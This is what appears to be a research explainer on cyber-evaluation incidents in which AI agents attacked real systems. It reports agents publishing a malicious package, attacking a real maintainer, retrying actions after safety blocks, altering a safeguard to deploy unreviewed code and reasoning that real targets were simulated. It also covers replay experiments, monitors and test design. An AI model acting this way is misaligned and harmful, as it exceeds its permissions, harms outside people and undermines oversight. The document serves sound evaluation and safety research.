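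The model did sometimes say that the consequences were real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that during the original incident, an agent wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on with the attack. (GitHub is a website where developers share and review code.) The model could accept that the website was real and still treat the people on it as characters. In one simulated run, Järviniemi and colleagues found it reasoning that another user was real but the conversation was "presumably staged".

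#### Bad arguments that all lead the same way

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it supported its wrong answers with poor arguments. The researchers listed 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid. Mythos 5 cited the file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, described earlier, in 90% of responses. It also cited the maintainer's profile for mentioning AI coding tools (83%) and inviting contributions (49%), although both are common among human developers.

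Several arguments were circular. In 34% of responses, the model reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must have been put there as the way in. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which was the point in dispute. In a few cases, Mythos 5 treated agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of a high-quality simulation, when such agreement is evidence that the setting is real.

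Every invalid argument the researchers recorded supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference. However, counting bad arguments partly repeats the finding that Mythos 5 gave the wrong answer more often, because a model that correctly answers that the maintainer is real is unlikely to argue for a simulation.

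The timing of the errors is firmer evidence of bias. Starting from the summary with all 16 edits, the researchers let Mythos 5 continue its attack in 25 runs and questioned it after every turn. The longer it went on, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with its task, and the more invalid arguments it used. The researchers then asked Opus 5 whether the results of the model's actions justified this change. Opus 5 judged that the results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in one. Opus 5 may have misjudged some runs, but it would have to be wrong about most of them for the evidence to explain the trend.

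Telling models to find out whether the maintainer was real and report back didn't help. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while other models said "real" in most of theirs. The simulator produced the results of these investigations, so it is unclear what a careful investigator should have concluded. The difference between the models is still striking because they faced the same simulator.

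### Error, bias or indifference?

A model might continue an attack because it has sincerely misread the evidence, because its commitment to the task distorts its reading, or because it pays little attention to whether anyone involved is real. These explanations lead to different predictions. Järviniemi and colleagues use "motivated reasoning" for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

| | Sincere error | Biased reasoning | Indifference |
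|---|---|---|---|
| **A fresh copy sees the evidence alone** | It makes the same mistake | It reads the evidence correctly | It reads the evidence correctly |
| **The model's mistakes** | Fall on both sides | Favour continuing | Are rare, because it seldom considers the question |
| **Answers during the run** | Follow the evidence | Shift as the model becomes more committed | Admit the risk without changing the plan |
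| **Proof that the target is real** | Stops the attack | Stops it, unless the model finds another excuse | Makes no difference |

Sincere error is more plausible than the incidents' outcomes might suggest. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and a model that works from its own misleading summaries may honestly repeat an old mistake. But this explanation would need to explain why the mistakes all favour continuing, and why acknowledgement of harm doubles when the model thinks its operators will not see it. It also fits poorly with the fact that fresh copies of Mythos 5 read most of the same evidence correctly.

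Indifference fits other parts of the record. Mythos 5 often ignored the question of whether its surroundings were real, and Anthropic found five cases in which it responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful, though, and a wholly indifferent model would have little reason to keep arguing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic recreated the scenario in simulation, the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm never included a statement that both the systems and the people or bots it met were real. In 76% of those runs it treated everything as simulated, and in 24% it accepted the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It seems to have needed some justification of this kind, even a weak one, to do severe harm.

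Biased reasoning is therefore the best single explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, though indifference probably played some part. It also fits the internal research model, which can hardly have been indifferent to a question it tested at such length. Opus 4.7, by contrast, saw that its target was real and carried on. When Anthropic's researchers replayed key moments, its reasoning questioned who owned the target or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time. It was indifferent to permission, so it would have scored well on a test that measured only whether it noticed real systems.

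The prediction about how the model responds to proof is the hardest to check without changing what the model sees, and the first attempts disagree. When Anthropic's researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that Mythos 5 was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route to publishing the package, as we would expect if its reasoning were biased. In UK AISI's replays it attacked despite 16 edits, which looks more like indifference. The two teams supplied their evidence in different forms and at different places in the model's context, so the results may differ as much because of how the teams presented the evidence as because of how the model judged it.

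## What happens when evaluators plant evidence that a target is real?

Recorded incidents show how a model responded to the evidence it happened to see. To learn whether that evidence affected its behaviour, evaluators have to change only the evidence. Anthropic and UK AISI both did this by replaying their own incidents with edited records. Ordinary cues that a target was real changed what the models wrote much more than what they did. Explicit prohibitions were far more effective, although models sometimes violated them.

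### How a replay works

Before any of these incidents came to light, UK AISI published *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* (April 2026), which concerns methods for understanding when and why models act against their users' intentions. The replays address the narrower question of whether a model behaves better when it sees better evidence of real stakes.

The evaluators first choose a decision point, a moment in the recorded run just before the model does something that matters. They restore the model's context up to that point, including its instructions, history and half-finished plan, and then make one change. They might rewrite the latest output so that a website presents a genuine security certificate (a reality cue) or an invented one (a simulation cue). Ideally they also try an edit of about the same length that has no bearing on whether the site is real.

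As in the replays described earlier, the model then continues many times while another model makes up the responses to its commands. Graders, usually language models, score each continuation on whether the model wrote that its target might be real and, separately, on what it did. If a cue changes neither score, the model may have missed it. If the cue changes only the first score, the model noticed it but carried on.

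Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will probably be too strict in the others. Replays also keep the original run's history, even when the last output is edited, so a model that attacks in a replay may partly be continuing its earlier behaviour.

### Mythos 5 noticed the cues and kept going

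Anthropic replayed the PyPI run from two points. At action 58, Mythos 5 was exploring the systems it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The researchers edited the output before each point, or inserted a new one, to include details such as genuine or fake certificate information, then let the model take five more turns.

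| | Simulation cue | No edit | Reality cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the target might be real (action 67) | Almost never | About 11% | About 88% |
| Acted outside its sandbox (action 67) | About 45% | About 45% | About 45% |
| Acknowledged possible real-world impact when asked (both points combined) | 3% | 10% | 17% |

At action 58, the model acted outside its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it during a test) in a higher share of replays, roughly 74% to 89%, and the cues again made no clear difference. This result is less worrying than the one at action 67. At action 58 the model was only looking around, and it could reasonably keep looking after learning that the internet is real. That doesn't excuse continuing at action 67, where its next step was to commit to a plan for publishing malicious code.

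The gap between the 88% and the 17% is large enough to suggest that Mythos 5 could write that a site looked real while denying that its own actions would affect anyone. The 17% combines both points, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, and its error bar overlaps with that of the unedited replays. An evaluator who counted remarks about realism would have concluded that the model nearly always noticed the real stakes, but its answers to the follow-up question suggest that it seldom did.

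Anthropic then added one line to the edited output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and "not a range replica". After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Looking for a simulated substitute is defensible, since the assignment was to attack simulated machines, but a model that keeps searching for one may rationalise treating the next real system as simulated. The added line is also unnatural. Real network tools do not normally print a line saying they are not part of a cyber range, so an agent that has wandered onto the internet by accident will probably never see one. The experiment shows that Mythos 5 usually gives up a plan when told outright that the target is real, but it had failed to do so when the evidence was the kind that real systems produce.

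### Evidence from outside and reasoning from inside

The researchers edited the evidence in some replays of the internal research model and its reasoning in others. To edit the reasoning, they wrote the opening of the model's next chain of thought and let it continue. All the replays started at the point where the model had recognised a real company and stopped. It did both again in only 5.5% of unedited replays.

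| Edit | De-escalated within ten turns |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Inserted reasoning that the surroundings are simulated | 0% |
| Neutral inserted reasoning | 14% |
| Inserted reasoning that the surroundings are real | 100% |

Anthropic concludes from the drop to zero that the rare decisions to stop depended on evidence of a real company. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of replays. If the true rate had stayed at 5.5%, 50 replays would contain no de-escalation about 6% of the time by chance, and 100 replays about one time in 300.

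The 100% result is the least informative in the table about the model's judgment, because the researchers inserted the conclusion and so did the noticing and interpreting for the model. They also wrote it in what looked like the model's own voice, and a language model tends to continue a text consistently with how it began. A model given a planted certificate can still ignore it or explain it away, as it could outside a test.

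Even the neutral insertion raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, perhaps because any fresh start to the reasoning interrupts the model's focus on its task. Some of an edit's effect can therefore come from the act of editing, so the fair baseline for the 100% is 14%, not 5.5%. The Mythos 5 test has the same problem because it compared its reality and simulation cues with an unedited record and had no neutral edit.

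Inserting reasoning still helps evaluators find which step failed. When the internal research model started from the premise that its surroundings were real, it always stopped. It therefore seems to have more trouble reaching that conclusion, or holding on to it, than acting on it. Mythos 5 carried on at the same rate in the replays with reality cues, even though it wrote in most of them that its target might be real. However, "might be" is a weaker premise than the one the researchers gave the internal model.

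A further experiment used evidence from the environment. The researchers replayed the period in which the internal model was testing whether its internet was real, but showed it only unambiguous signs that it was. The model read them correctly, never tried to engage the real targets, and always went on to look for simulated targets that might be valid. This is better evidence of judgment than the inserted reasoning, because the model had to draw the conclusion itself. The unambiguous evidence arrived before the model had attacked any outsiders, whereas the company's name came up hundreds of actions into an attack. Either the earlier timing or the stronger evidence could explain why the model responded so much better here than in the experiment with the company's name.

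### A real target and a forbidden one

Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real company, so Anthropic did not expect more evidence of this to change anything. The researchers tested this by adding a domain registration record showing that the business had existed for years. In other replays, they kept the target the same and changed the evidence about permission.

| Added to the record | Only read pages or data | Altered data, tried to bypass the login, or scanned | Total acting on the target |
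|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Domain registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system refusing access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition (2.1% is one in 48, and 47.9% is 23). If that was the sample size, the two-point difference made by the registration record has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of realism. Chance is very unlikely to explain the effect of the banner, which cut the total by 46 points and the more intrusive actions from ten replays to one.

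Opus 4.7 would therefore look incorrigible in a test that varied only whether the target was real, and quite responsive in one that varied only whether it had authorisation. The fix would be to make the model check for permission, since it already accepted that the company existed.

The banner was less effective than the operator's note, perhaps because an agent could mistake it for part of the exercise. A designer could put a banner refusing access on a practice target to make it realistic, and an agent in a capture-the-flag exercise is supposed to get past the target's defences. An instruction from the operator doesn't leave that doubt about whether the refusal is real. But the note was also more forceful and appeared in a different part of the context, the user's turn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra effect came from who was refusing permission and how much from the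 wording or position.

The two kinds of cue also partly overlap, because a banner of this kind suggests a working system as well as a refusal. This matters little for Opus 4.7, which already believed the system was real, but it would make the result harder to interpret for a model like Mythos 5, which kept denying that it was real. An experiment could avoid the problem by adding the same refusal to an obviously simulated machine.

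Anthropic also looked at what the models did after an automated safety check blocked one of their actions. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally dropped the real target and went back to gathering information. The internal research model rarely tried to continue its attack. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, so to some extent it treated the block as an obstacle to overcome.

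### Reminders that wear off

Mythos 5 did respond to a direct statement of its limits. Anthropic replayed the PyPI run from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems and accounts named in the task. This cue concerned authorisation, not whether anything was real.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
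| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. Its researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth. Most of the drop in the rate comes after a single turn. The rate falls by only five points between the second turn and the third, so it might level off, though it might also keep falling. Three turns are too few to predict how well a reminder given at the start would work by the end of the full run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions.

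The figures don't quite describe how a live agent would forget an instruction. If the turns after the reminder were copied unchanged from the original recording, the model had written them without seeing the reminder. In the replay, it would then see the instruction followed by up to three turns in which it had apparently disobeyed. A live agent would seldom get that far, because nine times out of ten it would have stopped at once. The 40% may therefore measure how often Mythos 5 returns to an instruction after breaking it.

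Distance could also explain the decline, because a message might lose influence once it is no longer the latest in the context, whatever comes after it. Evaluators could distinguish this from momentum by putting three harmless turns after the reminder in some replays and three turns of attack in others. If the model stopped equally often in both, its own misconduct would not be the cause of the decline.

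### A way to give up

Some agents carry on because they have no good way to stop, as the early version of Opus 4.6 did when its abort command failed. Anthropic tested whether a working exit would have helped the internal research model. Its revised instructions allowed it to end the task with a specific command, without penalty, if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible and it gave a valid justification.

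The model quit within four turns in every replay that started from the point where it discovered that its target had gone down. It quit within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real.

The earlier calculation of when an agent should stop assumed that stopping costs nothing. If an agent instead expects to lose S by giving up, it will prefer to continue whenever B − pH is greater than −S, which means whenever

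p < (B + S)/H

With B = 1 and H = 100, an expected penalty of S = 4 raises the threshold from 1% to 5%. An agent that read the evidence correctly could then continue at a risk it would otherwise refuse. A penalty-free exit is meant to reduce S to zero.

Anthropic reads the results as a sign that the model was somewhat reluctant to attack systems that could be real. The difference between the two points doesn't fit that reading very well. If concern about real systems had been the main reason for quitting, the model should have quit more readily while it was considering whether the internet was real. It quit less readily, even though it had more turns in which to do so and its original target was still down. By then it had reached the internet while looking for that target. A simpler explanation is that the model readily accepted an exit when its target had just disappeared, but became more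 reluctant once it had begun a search that might still let it finish. Offering the same exit alongside a simulation cue would help distinguish between these explanations, because an agent worried about real victims should quit less often when it has reason to think there are none.

### Sixteen edits and a prohibition

In the UK AISI replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking the software maintainer no matter how many of the 16 clarifications its summary contained. Järviniemi and colleagues increased the number in steps of two and ran the model 25 times at each step, with up to 50 turns per run. They chose the clarifications at random from those compatible with one another. With all 16 included, the model attacked in 25 of 25 runs, so the true rate is unlikely to be below about 89%.

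Some of the clarifications addressed whether the situation was real, such as a statement that the model was on the live public internet. Others weakened the maintainer's supposed connection with the exercise by attributing the appearance of the maintainer's account to a coincidence of keywords. One stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and another mentioned consequences for real people as a warning. The researchers based some edits on the excuses Mythos 5 had given when questioned, for instance removing details it had cited as signs of a simulation.

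The number of edits is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, because the edits mix reality, relevance, authorisation and harm. One plain statement that real people will suffer the consequences should outweigh several details about an account's history. This mixture matters less for Mythos 5, which did not stop even with all the edits in place. For models that stopped in some runs, evaluators would want to know which edits those runs contained.

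The researchers then added a section headed with a correction of the scope and an instruction not to attack. With this on top of the 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in 3 runs out of 25. The prohibition therefore stopped the model in most runs, which the evidence had failed to do, although 12% is a high rate of disobedience for such a clear order. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would normally come in the system's or user's instructions and not in a summary, where a model might give it less weight. The order also came at the very end of the summary, and Anthropic's reminder worked best when it was the latest thing in the context, so the order's position may have helped as well as its wording.

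#### Why the two teams got different answers

Mythos 5 gave up its original route when Anthropic told it that the internet was real, but attacked anyway when UK AISI told it the same thing. The model was in a different situation each time.

Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a long summary, after the model had acted against the maintainer. That summary also ranked possible next steps, most of which continued the same attack, so the model had to choose between new facts about the target and a plan that appeared to be its own.

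The longer runs also gave Mythos 5 more opportunities to resume the attack. If a model had a 5% chance of resuming an attack on each turn, it would do so in about 23% of five-turn replays and 92% of 50-turn replays. Anthropic's 0% also covers only uploads by one route, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. These differences don't fully explain the gap between 0% and 100%, but together they make the two results compatible with a model that readily abandons a plan it has barely begun but hardly ever does so once the plan is under way.

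Mythos 5 attacked in every run of the UK AISI replay despite the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in only 9% of these runs, the model considered whether the results of its commands were simulated. These written suspicions are far too rare to explain attacks in every run, though the model may have had others that it didn't write down.

### Designing better cues

These experiments suggest how evaluators could plant evidence so that the results are easier to interpret. The first requirement is a range of cues between a certificate, which left Mythos 5's conduct unchanged at action 67, and a flat declaration, which ended its original plan. Strength has a natural measure, the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more often a detail occurs in real surroundings than in simulated ones. If an agent starts with a probability p₀ that its target is real, and its threshold for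 stopping is t, it should stop once

L > [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

An agent that starts out thinking there is a 0.1% chance the target is real, and stops when that chance reaches 1%, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. Evaluators could test cues with ratios of 1, 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 and find the strength at which half the runs stop. A model that needs a ratio of 1,000 is taking too many risks with other people's systems, and one that stops at 1 will be useless in practice exercises.

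Evaluators can estimate the ratios by counting how often a detail appears in a collection of real and practice systems, which shows how much the detail should matter. They can also show the detail to fresh copies of the model and ask how strongly it suggests that a system is real, to find out how much of its significance the model can recognise. If the two estimates differ widely, the model lacks knowledge, and its conduct in the test is poor evidence of bias.

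#### Matching the opposite cue

Each reality cue needs a simulation cue of the same form, length and strength, together with a neutral version. In Mythos 5's answers to the follow-up question, simulation cues cut acknowledgement of real impact from 10% to 3%, while reality cues raised it only to 17%. The odds fell by a factor of about 3.6 in the first case and rose by a factor of about 1.8 in the second. A model biased towards continuing would produce this asymmetry, but so would an unbiased model if the fake certificate was the clearer clue. The error bars are also wide enough that the asymmetry could be due to chance. If the cues were known to be equally strong, evaluators could rule out at least one of these explanations.

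Evaluators also have to watch for cues that nobody planted. In April 2026, UK AISI described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. An agent that can do this may have strong evidence about its surroundings before it reaches the planted certificate. To find out what the model believes without the certificate, evaluators could run each scenario with only the neutral cue and ask some copies whether they think the target is real.

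#### Varying permission separately

Reality and authorisation should vary independently, and permission needs three settings, because an operator can grant it, deny it or say nothing.

| | Simulation cue | Reality cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission granted** | Continue | Continue carefully, within the agreed limits |
| **Nothing said** | Continue if the target appears to belong to the exercise | Stop or ask |
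| **Permission denied** | Stop | Stop |

Evidence that a target is real matters most in the middle row. In the other two rows, an agent can behave acceptably by following its instructions, without considering whether the target is real. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents fall in the middle row because they set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Most of the edits that reliably changed the models' behaviour moved the prompts to the bottom row.

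A model that stops when the operator forbids an attack has therefore shown only that it follows instructions. It may still attack a stranger's system when no operator is watching and the only warning is a login page. The top row is a useful check for the opposite error, since a model that refuses a properly authorised test of a real system is probably reacting to the word "real" rather than considering what it is permitted to do.

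#### Early and late

Evaluators should place the same cue at different points in separate runs: before the model has a plan, just after it commits to one, and after its first harmful action. If the cue stops the model early but not late, the late failures are more likely to come from commitment to the plan than from not knowing that the target is real. After an early cue, evaluators should let the model continue live instead of inserting the cue into a recorded run, so that the model writes every later turn after seeing it. They also need to check whether the cue survives when the software summarises the context, because a model is unlikely to act on a warning that its own summary has turned into part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues had to replace words such as "personas" with "people" before starting, even in the replays they counted as having no clarifications.

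Every condition, including those with simulation cues, should give the model a working way to stop, because a model that cannot stop will look as if it chose to continue. The graders who score conduct should see only what the model did, so that a persuasive argument in its reasoning can't make an attack look harmless. They also need more than two categories, because a model may narrow its attack, look for a simulated substitute, stop, or undo the damage. In the UK AISI replays, models that stopped attacking typically did not undo what they had already done to the maintainer.

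## How can a test contain real stakes without putting anyone at risk?

Evaluators can't safely give a model access to a stranger's computer to see whether it attacks. They can use a simulation instead, but the model may correctly conclude that the target isn't real and then attack it. Anthropic could not remove this problem from its recreations of the 2026 incidents, and UK AISI had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which it tested without any real network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the target isn't real, its attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real one.

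Evaluators have several partial ways around this, which differ in how much of the situation is real.

| Approach | What is real | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A more convincing simulation | At most the software and machines the agent uses | The model recognises the simulation |
| Recorded work with simulated tools | The user's request, the files and the earlier conversation | Rare failures don't turn up, and invented tool results may look wrong |
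| Systems the evaluator owns, or people who have consented | The consequences, within limits | The agent affects somebody who never agreed, or guesses that the target is bait |
| Logs of ordinary use | Everything | Any harm has already happened, and nobody can vary the evidence |

### Building a better simulation

An automated auditor is an AI system that tests a model by simulating a scenario and playing the other parts in it. Anthropic and UK AISI both use Petri, an open-source auditor that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and the auditor writes the model's standing instructions and the user's messages. When the model runs a command, the auditor invents the output. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A separate judge model reads the finished transcript and scores the tested model's conduct.

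When a language model, called the auditor, simulates the environment, a new scenario needs only a short description, whereas a cyber range needs a network of computers. The drawback is that almost everything the tested model sees is written by the auditor, and this can be noticeable. Anthropic gives the example of messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them. Long runs are harder to simulate because a file the auditor invents at step 10 must have the same contents at step 200. The auditor also tries to draw out misconduct, so Anthropic thinks the rates of harmful action in these tests are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

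Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how realistic audits look using a "realism win rate". A judge sees an audit transcript beside a transcript from real use and has to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it picks the audit, so 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Petri's win rate started at 4.6% in audits for reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. When the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the average rose to 32.8%.

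The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This might mean that the cruder audits were accurate enough, or that the models recognised both versions as tests, since the improved audits still lost two comparisons in three. Cheating on a coding task is also as wrong in a simulation as outside one, whereas attacking a practice target is not as wrong as attacking a real one. Realism may therefore matter more in tests of whether a model notices real stakes.

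Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and further measures to improve realism. The current version, Petri 3.0, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the software around the tested model separately. An add-on called Dish runs the model inside the software of a real coding agent. According to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, the model then receives the same instructions and tool definitions as in production, so the auditor has fewer details to invent. In tests on coding agents, Dish raised the realism win rate for every model, but the rate stayed below 50% even when the auditor also revised its moves in response to the tested model's criticism.

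Two evaluators who use Petri may achieve very different levels of realism. Petri has a filter that holds the auditor's output to a minimum realism score, but it is off by default, according to the tool's documentation (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Petri*). Realism also depends on the model under test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran one Petri scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation, while no model outside the Gemini family did so in more than two.

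The win rate is also limited here because it needs real transcripts for comparison. There are many transcripts of ordinary coding sessions but few of an agent coming across a stranger's server. Anthropic has published one, the Mythos 5 transcript, which other researchers can use.

Evaluators can also make the machines more realistic. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public capture-the-flag exercises to building its own ranges, with varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. Working machines respond consistently, so nobody has to invent their responses. But the company that supposedly owns them is still fictional, so a model that identifies it as fictional is correct.

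### Replaying recorded work

Evaluators can also take test situations from records of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes an older model's last response from a recorded conversation and has a new model write a replacement.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built such a test from 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced a new final turn for every task. Another language model simulated the results of their commands, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace to make those results accurate. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

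| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

If the two models were equally prone to serious misconduct, a gap this large in level 3 flags would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks an action as part of a broader misaligned plan, but finding none in 54,218 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000.

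OpenAI's published level 3 examples mostly concern authorisation. In one, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read workplace messages. In another, it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. The recorded tasks came from people with real systems, so these replays are good evidence about how a model treats its permissions at work. They are probably less informative about how it treats strangers' systems, because ordinary engineering tasks seldom give an agent reason to attack them.

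To measure realism, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell the replays from the originals, and it mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI raised this rate from 11.6% to 49.5% by giving the tool simulator the original run, the code repository, a database of past tool results and read-only connections to outside services. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original recordings, which came from several models.

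OpenAI can also check its predictions after a release, which few other tests allow. Across several GPT-5 models, its predicted rates of misconduct in ChatGPT were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. A 1.5-fold error would not cancel a halving, and a fault in the simulator would probably affect both models in the Astra comparison.

#### What the replays miss

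OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, 54,218 tasks would have only about a 24% chance of containing at least one case. An attack on an outsider could be even rarer and do far more damage than the misconduct that the replays detect.

The new model also joins each task late, taking one turn in a conversation where an older model has already made the earlier decisions. That turn can include many commands, but Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions between committing to its plan and publishing the package, so a single turn could miss much of how a model's conduct develops. Old tasks may also differ from what people will ask of a more capable model.

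The monitor's ratings relied on each model's chain of thought. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, so some of the fall in flags may be due to a change in what the model wrote rather than what it did. Despite the overall fall, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

Outside evaluators can't easily repeat the exercise because the recordings are private. When OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to be useful for chat, but WildChat contains no long agent runs in which a model might reach somebody's server.

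### Real systems with willing owners

Evaluators can allow real damage if it falls on their own equipment. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and planted a second copy of the flag in a service outside the authorised target. One of these services was an internal software registry with a security hole. A model that broke in would exceed its permission but compromise only a decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

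The decoys let the evaluator observe misconduct without endangering outsiders, but a model that assumes they are part of the test is right. Sol sometimes reasoned about how the trap had been built. To create real stakes, the evaluator would need a system that does useful work for people outside the exercise, such as a booking website, as well as a tested backup and the owner's consent to the risk.

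People can also agree to take part. A software maintainer might agree to let an agent contact them without notice at some point in the next six months. The agent would find a real person with a real history, and would be wrong to dismiss them as fictional. The maintainer's consent would not excuse an attack, because the agent would not know about that consent when deciding what to do.

A test with volunteers needs a closed channel through which the agent can reach only the participants, because consent covers only the people who gave it. When Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, fifteen outside systems installed it, and nobody could have asked all their owners for consent in advance.

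The size of the stakes is also hard to get right. If the worst outcome is clearly just a nuisance, a sensible agent may well continue even when it thinks there is a substantial chance that its target is real. The harm therefore has to look serious to the agent but actually be recoverable, so testers need to hide backups and other precautions from it.

Some real deployments already have limited stakes. Lynch and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which an AI agent runs a shop inside an office. The customers and their money are real, but a bad decision can do only limited damage. Such a project can show how an agent treats people in ordinary business, though it gives the agent little reason to break into anything.

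### Learning from logs

Logs of ordinary use avoid the problem of making a test realistic. OpenAI studied ChatGPT using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details and excluding users who had not allowed their conversations to be used this way. But a model has no such logs before its release, when the developer most needs to know how it will behave. People also bring different tasks to different models, so a fall in misconduct between two generations may come from a change in the tasks.

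Somebody still has to find the relevant cases. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on three of the company's own incidents. The monitor would probably have caught two of them but missed the most worrying one, Mythos 5's attack.

Logs may be most useful as a source of test situations. Evaluators could collect moments when an agent came across a system it had no permission to use, including those when it turned back, and replay them with several models and simulated tools. Every model would then face the same real situation, and none could affect the system's owner.

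### Is open internet access worth the risk?

UK AISI had allowed internet access because human attackers have it. After the July incident, it decided that staff must justify such access each time, and began building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. It is also introducing monitoring, which it lacked in July, that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Its designers will now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its assigned task, and will check that each task has a legitimate solution.

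Anthropic paused external security tests of its unreleased models while it changed its rules. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new classifier now monitors for attempts to probe or leave that environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such commands before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners must use sealed environments by default and check them before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close human supervision. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic first works with the partner to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

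Security specialists disagree about how far to go. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that evaluators can measure a model's abilities only under conditions close to the actual threat. He and others suggest controlled internet access for certain models. (Irregular built the misconfigured exercises in Anthropic's incidents.) Stella Biderman, who heads the research nonprofit EleutherAI, wants tests on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. She made the case to TechCrunch, in a report reposted as Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?*

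The security expert Bruce Schneier defended UK AISI's work in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He argued that attackers will use these models, so defenders need to know what the models can do. This is a good reason to test hacking ability, but not necessarily to do so on the open internet. UK AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools, but a local copy of the software or a short list of permitted sites could meet much of that need.

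Internet access has a stronger justification in tests of judgment, because it supplies genuine reality cues. But even good monitoring leaves some risk. If evaluators carry out N runs, a share a of them include an attempted attack, and the monitor stops a share c of those, the expected number of runs in which an attack gets through is

N × a × (1 − c)

UK AISI saw a 21% rate of unsanctioned action in Mythos 5. At that rate, even with a monitor that stops 99% of attempts, about two in 1,000 runs would harm or endanger somebody. A safer model doesn't necessarily make the whole test safer, because measuring a rarer behaviour takes more runs. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warned in Insurance Journal that some victims may also go unnoticed.

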